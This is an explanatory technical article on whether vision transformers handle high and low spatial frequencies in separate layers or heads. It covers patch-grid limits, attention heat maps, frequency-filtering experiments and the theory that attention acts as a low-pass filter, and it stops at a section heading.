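# Do vision transformers process high and low spatial frequencies separately? What attention rollout, layers and heads can show

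## Vision transformers, spatial frequency and attention maps

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers, and processes the vectors with attention, which lets each patch take in information from every other. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020) introduced the standard design. They kept it as close as possible to the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017) designed for machine translation.

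Spatial frequency measures how fast brightness changes across a picture. It is low in a clear sky, where brightness changes slowly, and high in fur, where it changes every few pixels. People often say that some layers of a ViT, or some of the attention units ("heads") inside a layer, handle high frequencies, meaning texture and edges, while others handle low frequencies, meaning overall structure. The usual evidence is a heat map of attention weights laid over the photograph. The weights come from a single head or from attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of all layers together. How much such a map can show depends on how the image is processed before attention is applied.

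### One image through the network

ViT-Base, the smallest model in the 2020 paper, can divide a 224 × 224-pixel photograph of a zebra into 16-pixel patches, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, the patch embedding, to get a vector that also happens to have 768 entries. This vector is the patch's token, and its entries are its channels.

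A token doesn't include its patch's position in the image, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place on the grid. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out position information, accuracy in a quick ImageNet test fell only from about 64 to 61 percent. The network also adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts without any image content, collects information as it passes through the network, and supplies the vector that the classifier uses to predict "zebra".

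The 197 tokens now pass through 12 layers, each with an attention step and a small per-token network. In the attention step 12 heads work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices of its own and so obtains a query, a key and a value, 64 numbers apiece. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function named softmax turns a row of scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

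$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key, here 64. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.

The softmax part of the formula is the attention matrix, a table of 197 by 197 weights. Each row gives the share that one token draws from every token. The weights are never negative and each row sums to one, so a head's output for a token is a weighted average of value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces effective resolution and proposed using several heads to counteract this. Later theory treats the averaging as a low-pass filter, which weakens fast variation.

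Queries and keys determine where a head takes content from. The value matrix and the output weights determine what content it takes and which channels it writes the result to. The output weights are another learned matrix, which merges the 12 heads' results back into 768 channels. The attention matrix shows neither the value matrix nor the output weights, so two heads with identical attention matrices could move entirely different content.

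The layer then adds the merged result to its input tokens. Because of this residual connection, each layer only adds a change to the existing tokens, and information from the patch embedding can in principle reach the last layer intact. The second half of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, so patches exchange no information there. The MLP expands each token to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it back to 768, and the layer adds the result to the token.

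One zebra image produces 144 attention matrices, one for each head in each layer. Any row of any matrix could be shown as a heat map, but most published maps show only the class token's row, which isn't typical. In *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for studying the insides of vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) split token vectors into large sets of candidate features and counted how many were active in each layer. In the CLIP model they examined, deeper layers had more active features for the class token and fewer for the patch tokens.

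### Spatial frequency

*The Frequency Domain, without tears*, a set of lecture slides (Efros and Kanazawa, 2023), starts with a Salvador Dalí painting that contains two pictures at different spatial frequencies. Up close, the viewer sees Dalí's wife Gala looking out at the Mediterranean. From far enough away, the eye can no longer resolve the fast changes in the paint, and the slow ones that remain form a portrait of Abraham Lincoln.

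The Fourier transform makes this separation exact. Imagine a stack of transparent sheets, each printed with smooth, evenly spaced stripes at its own spacing, angle and strength. Any image is the sum of some such stack, and the transform gives the recipe. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a change of basis: the same information, expressed in waves where the original used pixels. For an image $f$ of $M$ by $N$ pixels the recipe is

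$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x,\,y} f(x,y)\,\exp\!\left[-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{M}+\frac{vy}{N}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over all pixels $(x,y)$, counted from zero, while $u$ and $v$ are the number of cycles of a wave that fit into the image along each axis. The size of $F(u,v)$ gives the strength of that wave, and its phase gives the position of the crests. The term at $u=v=0$ represents the average brightness, which engineers call the DC component. The simple example image in the online course text *Fourier transform* can be built from three waves, but photographs require far more.

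Cycles per image width is a convenient unit because anyone can count the cycles in a striped picture. Here, *image frequency* means frequency in this unit, measured on the input pixels.

### What a 14 by 14 grid can carry

Recording a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so a row of 224 pixels can hold waves of up to 112 cycles and a row of 14 tokens can hold waves of up to 7. Both limits apply along each axis; diagonal waves can be somewhat finer. In general, keeping one sample in every $d$ leaves room only for frequencies up to $\pi/d$ radians per pixel, a rule that *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) applies to another kind of image network. Setting $d$ to 16 gives 7 cycles across 224 pixels. *AaSP* (2025), a work on transformers for sound spectrograms, calls this limit the "post-patching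 Nyquist limit".

So frequency can also be measured across a ViT's tokens. One channel's values for the 196 patches, arranged in their 14 by 14 grid, form a small image with its own Fourier transform. *Grid frequency* is the rate at which a channel varies from token to token across the grid, and its maximum is 7 cycles along each axis.

Detail in the photograph between 7 and 112 cycles lies inside the patches, so it can reach the model only through the pattern of values across a token's channels. Suppose the zebra is replaced by vertical stripes with 28 cycles across the width. Each cycle takes 8 pixels, so every patch contains exactly two cycles and all 196 patches are identical. The patch embedding then produces 196 identical vectors. The grid frequency is zero although the image frequency is 28, but a striped patch can still give a different vector from a plain grey one, and any later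 layer could use the difference. With 30 cycles, each patch begins slightly further along in the cycle than the patch to its left. These shifts add up to two full cycles over the 14 patches, so a channel that responds to the stripes rises and falls twice across the grid, and an image frequency of 30 becomes a grid frequency of 2.

Engineers call this folding of fast waves into slow ones aliasing, and *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a defect of the ViT. It would be a defect in a single channel, where 30 cycles and 2 cycles could look alike. But a patch full of fine stripes and a patch with a gentle gradient can produce quite different patterns across 768 channels, so the two need not be confused. How much detail survives depends on the number of channels relative to the number of pixel values in a patch, so patch size matters.

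| Patch side (pixels) | Patch grid | Highest grid frequency (cycles per image width) | Pixel values in one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 × 7 | 3.5 | 3,072 |
| 16 | 14 × 14 | 7 | 768 |
| 14 | 16 × 16 | 8 | 588 |

With 16-pixel patches, ViT-Base maps 768 pixel values to 768 channels, so it need not lose any information. With 32-pixel patches it maps 3,072 values to 768 channels, so at least three quarters of the possible directions of variation are lost at the first step. Which ones remain depends on training and has to be checked empirically. Dosovitskiy and colleagues looked at the principal components of the learned filters in a larger model with 32-pixel patches and thought they resembled a plausible basis for the fine structure within a patch. They judged this by eye, but it suggests that the embedding keeps more than each patch's average colour. Patches of 14 pixels have fewer values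 to fit into the channels, but they raise the grid limit only from 7 to 8 cycles.

Larger input images also don't close the gap between the frequency limits of the patch grid and the pixels. At 384 pixels, a resolution Dosovitskiy and colleagues often used for fine-tuning, 16-pixel patches form a 24 by 24 grid with a limit of 12 cycles per image width, while the pixels can carry up to 192. The ratio between the two limits always equals the patch's side length in pixels.

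Two experiments give an idea of how much the grid matters in practice. Qian and colleagues inserted a smoothing module at various points in DeiT-S, a small ViT trained only on ImageNet. Smoothing across tokens directly after the patch embedding lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.8 to 79.5 percent, while smoothing the output of the attention step raised it to 80.7 percent. Their module also contains a normalisation step and learned parts, so the gain is weak evidence about aliasing itself.

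The placement of the patch grid still has a modest effect on current models. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, shifted the grid by half a patch without changing the model, so that different pixels shared a token. Averaging the predictions from four such grid positions improved the labelling of street scenes by DINOv3, a recent ViT, from 52.90 to 53.53 on a standard overlap score. Averaging over four ordinary small shifts of the image reached 53.22, so about half of the gain comes from averaging over shifts of any kind.

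### What a heat map can display

*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) includes code that produces a typical heat map. The program takes the class token's row of attention weights from one head, drops the entry for the class token itself, and arranges the remaining 196 weights in a 14 by 14 square. It then enlarges the square to 224 by 224 pixels and lays it, half transparent, over the photograph. Enlarging interpolates between the 196 weights and adds no information, so whatever the head does, the map cannot show texture finer than alternating light and dark patches, which is 7 cycles across the image.

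The zebra's stripes and all the other sharp detail in the finished figure come from the underlying photograph, though readers may well think they come from the attention map. The same authors' code for attention rollout multiplies the photograph by the map, so a patch with a high weight appears as a bright, sharp piece of the zebra.

*Heat-map frequency*, the third sense of the word, is how finely the map itself varies from patch to patch. It does not indicate the image frequency of the content that a head moves. Suppose a head gives every patch the same weight, 1/196, so that its map is flat and has frequency zero. If its value weights pick up the channels that respond to the 28-cycle stripes, the head still delivers the average amount of fine striping in the picture, which is high-frequency image content. Conversely, if a head puts all its weight on a single patch, its map is one sharp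 spike, as rich in high frequencies as a 14 by 14 map can be, but the value weights may pass on only that patch's mean colour.

Position encodings have another set of frequencies, which encode location and contain no image content. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sines and cosines with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 positions, and a ViT's learned position embeddings sometimes show a sinusoidal pattern too.

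### Texture and structure are not frequency bands

An edge contains both low and high spatial frequencies, so it doesn't fit the popular claim, which also pairs "texture and edges" with high frequency and "structure" with low frequency. In a picture whose left half is black and right half is white, the strongest wave has 1 cycle across the width, the next has 3 cycles and a third of the amplitude, the next has 5 cycles and a fifth of the amplitude, and so on up to the limit of the pixels. About 95 percent of the picture's variation, measured in squared amplitude, lies at 7 cycles or below. The rest makes the boundary sharp instead of blurred. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show that the transform of a simple box shape also contains high frequencies. An edge forms where waves of many frequencies have phases that line up, so a component that responds to edges could be responding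 to either band or to the alignment.

Texture doesn't correspond to a fixed spatial frequency either, because its frequency in the image depends on the camera's distance. If five of the zebra's stripes cross the frame, they form a texture in the ordinary sense, at roughly 5 cycles per image width, well within what the patch grid can represent. If the photographer steps back until the animal fills a tenth of the frame, the same coat moves to 50 cycles per image width.

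High frequencies can also carry structure. The method in the Toronto slides for keeping only the high frequencies is to subtract a blurred copy of an image from the original. Doing this to the photograph leaves something like a pencil outline, from which most people could still name the animal. If a model loses accuracy when an experimenter removes high frequencies, it may have lost texture or outlines, and we can't tell which from the drop in accuracy alone.

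### Three claims that need different evidence

"Vision transformers process high and low frequencies separately" can be a claim about the whole model, about a layer or about a head.

For the whole model, the claim is that its answers depend more on one band of image frequencies than on another. An experimenter can test this without examining the model's internals, by removing or disturbing a band in the input and measuring the change in accuracy. Even a clear result would not show whether the model processes the bands separately, because a network can depend heavily on low frequencies while each of its 144 heads handles a mixture of all frequencies.

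A claim about a layer can mean two things. It may mean that the tokens at that depth vary quickly or slowly across the patch grid, which a Fourier transform of the channels can measure. Or it may mean that the channels at that depth still contain fine detail from the photograph, which can be tested with a linear probe, a simple regression fitted to the tokens to see what can be read from them. The two tests would give opposite answers for the 28-cycle stripes, because the tokens would not vary across the grid but every token would contain fine detail. Because of the residual connection, the tokens that leave layer 9 also contain whatever layers 1 to 8 left there, so their spectrum describes an accumulated sum. Layer 9's own contribution is the difference between its output and its input.

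The claim that a particular head is specific to a frequency band needs the most evidence. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) fed images of sinusoidal stripes at various frequencies and angles to a ViT with 32-pixel patches and plotted the queries and keys of its heads. One head's plot sorted the patches by frequency along one axis and by angle along the other. Stripes finer than 3.5 cycles across the image are too fine for a 7 by 7 grid of patches to represent, so the head's sorting of those stripes must rest on the channels, and a heat map could not have displayed them. The plot shows which patches the head matches, but as Yeh and colleagues point out, attention weights leave out the information that flows between patches. To show that the head is specific to a band, one would have to show that the content it moves comes mainly from that band, that other heads differ from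 it in this respect, and that removing it stops the model from using the band.

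## Which image frequencies the whole model relies on

The claim about the whole model is the easiest to test. Much of the early work compares ViTs with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), an older family of image models that slide small learned filters across the image. The CNN is usually a ResNet, a standard design that comes in several depths.

### Filtering the test images

To find which frequencies a trained classifier relies on, experimenters remove some of them from test images and measure the model's accuracy on the filtered images. The images usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A program computes each image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves, then sets the waves outside a chosen frequency band to zero and converts the rest back into pixels. Keeping only the frequencies below a cut-off produces a low-pass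 image, which looks blurred, while keeping only those above it produces a high-pass image, a grey field with faint outlines. Repeating the test at many cut-offs shows how accuracy changes with the cut-off.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tested ViTs and ResNets on low-pass filtered images. As the filter removed more fine detail, accuracy fell steeply for ResNets but much less for ViTs. They concluded that ViT predictions depend far less on high frequencies. However, they used pretrained models from several public collections, so the models could differ in training as well as architecture.

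In another experiment from the same work, Ghiasi and colleagues masked the background of each photograph. A ViT-B with 16-pixel patches kept 95.6 percent of its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses), against 89.7 percent for ResNet-50. With only the background left, they kept 31.6 and 18.7 percent. The ViTs kept more of their accuracy whichever part of the picture was missing, so their tolerance of blur may come more from a general tolerance of incomplete pictures than from any preference among frequencies.

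Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, filtered in both directions and compared models trained with the same augmentations, the random alterations that stretch a training set. On intact images ViT-B reached 82.0 percent, ResNet-101 81.6 and ResNet-50 79.8. ViT-B beat both ResNets on low-pass images and lost to both on high-pass images. ResNet-101 is almost as accurate as ViT-B on intact photographs, so overall quality can't explain the reversal. This is better evidence than a low-pass curve alone. (The printed formula for the filter takes the smaller of a wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies, which would let very fine vertical stripes into a "low-pass" image. That is probably a slip for the larger of the two.)

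The main problem with filtering tests is that the filtered images are unlike anything in the training data. If accuracy drops from 80 to 30 percent on high-pass images, part of the loss comes from the missing low frequencies and part from the model's unfamiliarity with grey images with faint outlines. The accuracy curve doesn't separate the two. Retraining on filtered images would make them familiar, but it would also produce a different model from the one under study.

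The bands also contain very different amounts of signal. In natural photographs, a wave's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account in its analysis. The number of distinct waves grows in proportion to frequency, so each octave (a doubling of frequency) holds about the same total power. A filter that removes everything from 1 to 28 cycles per image width takes away almost five octaves, while one that removes an equally wide band at the top, from 84 to 112 cycles, takes away less than half an octave. Removing the low band would therefore hurt performance more even in a model that favors neither band.

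### Adding noise to one band

An experimenter can also add noise to a frequency band instead of removing it. This method, called critical-band masking, comes from hearing research. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to 14 people and 76 networks. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut their contrast to 20 percent so that strong noise would not clip at black or white, and added noise confined to one octave. They tested seven octaves, centred from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, at four noise strengths. For each octave, they determined how much noise reduced accuracy to 50 percent in a 16-way choice. A bell curve fitted to these thresholds gives the "channel", the range of frequencies where noise impairs recognition.

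The human channel was one octave wide. The networks' channels were all wider. ViT-B had the narrowest, at 2.30 octaves, which is a fivefold range of frequencies. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks had the widest, at 5.98 octaves.

Low contrast and added noise are unfamiliar too, so this method shares the weakness of filtering. It also measures the harm from adding unwanted content, whereas filtering measures the harm from removing content. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the two approaches give different results even in people. In a ViT, aliasing on the patch grid could also let fine noise disturb computations on coarse structure, which would make the model look sensitive to a band it does not use.

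To make a Fourier heat map, the experimenter adds a wave of one frequency and fixed strength to every test image, records the model's error rate, and repeats this for every combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. The map shows how errors vary with frequency but doesn't measure attention. *FastDINOv2* (2025) used these maps to compare DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels, with a version trained using a frequency-based curriculum. The curriculum clearly reduced errors from waves at low-to-mid frequencies but increased errors from those at mid-to-high frequencies.

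*The Shape of Events* (2026) moved a band of noise from zero frequency up to the pixel limit and plotted accuracy against the noise's frequency. Two models had similar accuracy when the noise was in the lower half of the range but diverged when it was in the upper half, so testing only the lower half would have missed most of the difference.

### Removing wavelet sub-bands

A Fourier wave extends across the whole image, but a wavelet is short and local, so a wavelet transform records where in the image detail of a given fineness occurs. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of two by two pixels. It replaces each block with its average and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. The averages form an image of half the width and height, and the same procedure can then be applied to that image. All the differences of one type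 at one scale make up a sub-band. To ablate a sub-band, the experimenter sets its values to zero and rebuilds the image.

In *Wavelet-Based Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Transformers via Frequency-Aware Ablations*, Abraham, Hauenstein and Scheirer (2025) ablated frequencies in a ViT on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They report that high-frequency details, particularly those captured by Haar wavelets, "may influence" how faithful reconstructions are and how attention is distributed. They call the findings preliminary and ask for more rigorous evaluation on larger and more diverse data.

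That caution is justified. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and hold at most 16 cycles per image width, even when enlarged, so their "high frequencies" would be fairly coarse detail in a 224-pixel photograph. Haar sub-bands also match frequency bands poorly. Deleting the finest differences leaves flat blocks of two by two pixels, and the sharp edges between those blocks contain high frequencies too. Finally, a shift in the distribution of attention isn't enough to show that the model's answers depend on the deleted detail.

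The same transform can be used to find what a model's decision depends on. *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method* describes a search that starts with all of an image's wavelet coefficients and discards as many as possible while preserving the model's confidence. The search can remove up to 90 percent of them, but most wavelet coefficients of an ordinary photograph are close to zero anyway, which is why wavelets are useful for compressing images.

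### Taking the spectrum of an attribution map

Attribution methods leave the photograph intact and avoid the problem of unfamiliar images. They assign every pixel a number for its influence on the model's answer, typically from the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer changes as the pixel changes. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, a paper for the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, computed such maps for more than 150 models with three methods and took the Fourier transform of each map. They added up the energy $E(\omega)$ in all directions at each frequency $\omega$ and formed the score

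$$\Lambda=\sum_{\omega}\omega\,\frac{E(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}E(\omega')}$$

which is the map's average frequency, weighted by energy. A map with half its energy at 4 cycles and half at 20 scores 12.

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower scores, and at equal accuracy transformers scored slightly lower than CNNs. Garity and colleagues interpret the lower scores as greater reliance on low-frequency features. This is a correlation across models that also differ in size, data and training, so it can't show that relying on low frequencies makes a model more accurate.

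The score also measures heat-map frequency, which is only loosely related to image frequency. For example, a model could detect only stripes of 28 cycles by comparing the picture with a fixed striped template. Its gradient would be the template itself, so the gradient's spectrum would peak at 28 cycles. But programs often discard the gradient's sign before drawing the map. The dark and light halves of each cycle then look the same, and the energy moves to 56 cycles and to zero. If the program also smooths the map, only a soft blob over the striped area remains, and the score is very low even though the model uses only fine stripes.

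Garity and colleagues added a test that does change the input. They swapped the phases of the waves between images, which also swapped the positions of the edges. More accurate models followed the phase more closely, but even the best reached only about half of human performance.

A model can be easy to fool with fine patterns and still take most of its evidence from coarse ones, so large gradients at high frequencies don't establish that it relies on them. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) measured the gradients that an attacker would use to fool CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. In four versions of its ViT, between 89 and 95 percent of the gradient energy lay at mid-to-high frequencies. But a gradient spread evenly over all waves would also look overwhelmingly high-frequency, because a band that reaches 28 cycles along each axis of a 224-pixel image includes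 only about 6 percent of its waves. A gradient also gives the effect of a change of fixed size, while natural photographs contain little power in each fine wave.

### Current encoders

Most vision systems now build on large pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector for other programs to use. CLIP and the similar SigLIP were trained on images with captions, while DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 were trained on images alone. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, tested all four on images with all spatial frequencies below 32 cycles removed. They fitted a new linear classifier to 16 filtered images per class but left the encoders unchanged, so the encoders were still processing a kind of image they had not been trained for. The accuracies are averages over 11 datasets.

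| Encoder | Accuracy with only the frequencies from 32 cycles up (percent) | Share of the encoder's accuracy on intact images (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1 | 65 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 60 |
| SigLIP | 44.7 | 54 |
| CLIP | 36.7 | 49 |

All four models keep at least about half their accuracy on detail far finer than the patch grid's limit, so their channels must carry much of that detail. It can include outlines as well as texture.

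Wolff and colleagues tried roughly the opposite on a large open version of CLIP with 14-pixel patches. They shrank the test images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes all the original detail above 32 cycles. Accuracy in a 16-way choice fell from 78 to 75 percent. It fell to 72 percent with a blur that halves the strength of waves at about 17 cycles. Many of the test images have distortions such as added noise, and blurring removes some of this, so the loss could be larger on clean photographs.

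The two results come from different models and tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Together, though, they suggest that CLIP-type models can classify many images using only the frequencies below 32 cycles or only those above. Photographs carry redundant information across frequencies, so a model may be able to classify an image from one band without needing that band.

The same blur greatly changed *how* the model classified images. Some of the test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either object, the share that matched the shape rose from 60 to 96 percent, the same as for humans. In these images, at least, the texture cue came from the fine band.

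Results are less clear for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how sensitive two InternVL3 models are to contrast at different frequencies, and how much their accuracy fell when noise of equal strength was added to each frequency band. Accuracy fell most where sensitivity peaked. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that weak noise changed about half of the answers whether it was low-frequency, high-frequency or both. This is evidence against a simple dominance of low frequencies, though it may just mean that those answers were unstable under any small change.

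### Architecture, training and patch size

The comparison by Bai and colleagues is the most useful one here for judging how much of this is due to the transformer architecture itself, because it holds augmentation fixed. They also compared ViT-B with three modified transformers of similar size, which either include an operation resembling convolution or process the image at several scales. All four did about equally well on low-pass images, but the three modified designs did better than ViT-B on high-pass images. This fits the idea that the plain ViT design has a weakness at high frequencies.

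However, training can shift the balance within one architecture. Without strong augmentation, Bai and colleagues' ViT reached 76.7 percent accuracy on intact images. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, raised this to 80.8 percent; Mixup, which blends whole images, to 79.9 percent; and RandAugment, which applies random transformations, to 78.8 percent. The three ranked in the same order on low-pass images and in the reverse order on high-pass images. Learning from the outputs of a CNN raised ViT-B from 82.0 to 83.6 percent, and most of the improvement came from better use of high frequencies.

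Bai and colleagues then tried to correct this weakness through adversarial training. This method searches for a tiny change to each training image's pixels that raises the model's error as much as possible, then trains the model on both the altered image and the original. Changes confined to low frequencies left ViT-B at 81.9 percent accuracy. Changes confined to high frequencies brought it to 83.0 percent and also improved its accuracy on high-pass images. Unrestricted changes, which concentrate at high frequencies, gave 83.2 percent. The architecture was the same throughout, so it can't alone determine how well a ViT uses fine detail.

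Adversarial training doesn't push every model in that direction. Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet-50s that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received, and found that more training widened the frequency band in which noise did harm. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that adversarial fine-tuning shifted the filters of CLIP's patch embedding towards low frequencies. These results are compatible, because accuracy on filtered images, tolerance of noise and the shape of the first filters are different quantities. But they make it risky to assume that a training method has a single effect on frequency reliance.

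The effects of the training objective and the training data are harder to separate. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without captions, but they also learned from different images than CLIP did, and the DINOv2 collection was built around pictures resembling several of the 11 test datasets. Comparing the four encoders in the table therefore does not establish that training with captions makes a model neglect fine detail. Elsewhere in their work, Bensaid and colleagues used two other encoders that learned from the same pool of images, one with captions and one without. Running the frequency test on that pair would better isolate the effect of the objective, although the two also differ in size.

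The evidence on patch size is thin and mixed. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports nearly the same mid-to-high-frequency share of the gradient for two base-size CLIP models, 90.2 percent with 32-pixel patches and 89.0 percent with 16-pixel patches. Wolff and colleagues found that blurring changed the behaviour of CLIP-type models more with 14-pixel patches than with 32-pixel ones, and they suggest that small patches may favour fine texture. That would make sense if large patches discard more detail at the embedding, but models with small patches also tend to be larger, so model size could explain the difference.

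### From the whole model to its parts

*HAFI-VLM* (2026) reports that the spectra of hidden layers differ between CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labels. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) used linear probes on such layers to estimate the strength of each frequency band in the image, though a model does not necessarily use everything a probe can detect.

Tests on the whole model can't reveal a division of labour inside it, as a small example shows. Suppose two heads in a layer together deliver a coarse signal $L$ and a fine signal $H$. In one network, the first head delivers $L$ and the second delivers $H$. In another, otherwise identical network, each head delivers $\tfrac{1}{2}L+\tfrac{1}{2}H$. The layer adds the heads' outputs, so the sum is $L+H$ in both networks, and they give the same answer to every image. Their accuracy curves, noise thresholds and gradients are identical,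 yet only the first has heads devoted to a frequency band. An experimenter has to measure or remove single heads to tell the networks apart.

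## Self-attention as a filter on the patch grid

The literature often describes self-attention as a low-pass filter. This description concerns grid frequency, the variation from token to token, so it does not by itself mean that ViTs blur away texture. Strictly, it applies only to the attention matrix. The effect of the whole layer also depends on the value and output weights and on the residual connection. A row of 14 tokens is enough to show how.

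### Fourteen tokens in a ring

Bend one row of the patch grid into a ring, so that its last token sits next to its first, and let each token hold a single number, its value in one channel. Suppose that in some head every token draws half its weight from itself and a quarter from each neighbour. If the numbers form a wave with $k$ cycles around the ring, the head's output at token $m$ is

$$\tfrac14\cos\omega(m-1)+\tfrac12\cos\omega m+\tfrac14\cos\omega(m+1)=\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\omega\right)\cos\omega m$$

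where $\omega=2\pi k/14$ is the angle by which the wave advances from one token to the next. The wave keeps its shape, and the head only multiplies it by the factor in brackets, which engineers call the filter's response at that frequency. The response is 1 for a constant signal (the DC component) and falls steadily to 0 at 7 cycles, the fastest alternation the row can carry. This head is a low-pass filter in the ordinary sense.

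A head that puts all its weight on the left-hand neighbour shifts the row by one place and leaves every wave at full strength, so it is an all-pass filter. (Softmax never produces a weight of exactly one, but a large gap between scores gets very close.) A third head might put half its weight on the token itself and a quarter on the token two places away on each side. It would keep the fastest alternation intact, because tokens two places apart hold the same number in that pattern, but nearly remove waves of 3 or 4 cycles.

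If the value and output weights multiply the smoothing head's result by −0.5 before the layer adds it to the input, the response of the whole layer is $1-0.5\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\omega\right)$, which is 0.5 for a constant and 1 at 7 cycles. The layer is then a high-pass filter, although its attention matrix only smooths. Changing −0.5 to +0.5 makes it a low-pass filter without changing the heat map.

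| Filter | Constant | 1 cycle | 3 cycles | 7 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing head alone | 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Copying head alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-places-away head alone | 1 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Smoothing head, value weight +0.5, with residual | 1.5 | 1.48 | 1.31 | 1 |
| Smoothing head, value weight −0.5, with residual | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Copying head, value weight −0.5, with residual | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.01 | 1.5 |

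The layer in the last row subtracts half of each token's left-hand neighbour from the token itself, which makes it a crude edge detector.

In all these examples, every token uses the same pattern of weights. In a real ViT, the weights depend on the content, so each token has its own pattern, and an input wave at one frequency can produce output partly at other frequencies. Suppose one token in the ring holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. If every second token attends to the 1 and the others attend to a 0, the output alternates between 1 and 0 around the ring. This makes the alternating wave seven times as strong as in the input, without a residual connection or a negative value weight.

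### A theorem about repeated attention

The best-known argument that attention must be low-pass started from a practical puzzle: extra layers help ViTs less than one would expect. Earlier researchers had trained a 32-layer ViT that did worse than a 24-layer one, and had seen the tokens of deep models grow more and more alike, a tendency known as oversmoothing. To explain it, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, split each channel $z$ into its average over the $n$ tokens and everything else:

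$$\mathrm{DC}[z]=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}z,\qquad \mathrm{HC}[z]=z-\mathrm{DC}[z]$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $n$ ones, and HC stands for "high-frequency component". They call an operation $f$ a low-pass filter if, for every $z$, applying it again and again leaves only the average:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[f^{t}(z)]\rVert_2}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[f^{t}(z)]\rVert_2}=0$$

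Their first theorem is that every attention matrix produced by a softmax is a low-pass filter in this sense, whatever the queries and keys are. The proof rests on eigenvectors, the patterns that a matrix only rescales, and on eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so. Each row of an attention matrix sums to one, so a constant signal passes through unchanged and is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. All entries are positive, and for such matrices the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a single eigenvalue larger in size than all the others, the one whose eigenvector has only positive entries. Here that is the constant signal. Every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, so repeated multiplication shrinks everything except the constant. (The exception is a signal in which the surviving constant happens to be zero.)

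Wang and colleagues also describe the process as a random walk in which each row of the matrix gives the probabilities of stepping from one token to the others. After enough steps, the chance of being at a given token no longer depends on the starting point, so all rows of the repeated matrix are equal and every token receives the same mixture.

A corollary extends the theorem to layers with different attention matrices. Their product also has positive entries and rows that sum to one, so it is a low-pass filter under the definition. (Attention rollout uses products of this kind to explain a model's output.) But the result only describes what happens when the product is applied repeatedly, whereas a ViT applies it once.

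The difference matters in practice. The copying head from the ring, for example, puts 99 percent of its weight on the left-hand neighbour and spreads 1 percent evenly over all tokens. Each application multiplies the strength of every non-constant wave by 0.99. After a thousand applications, almost nothing is left of these waves, so the head is low-pass, as the theorem states. But after 12 applications, the depth of ViT-Base, each wave keeps 89 percent of its strength, and the finest wave has lost no more than the coarsest.

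### What counts as high frequency

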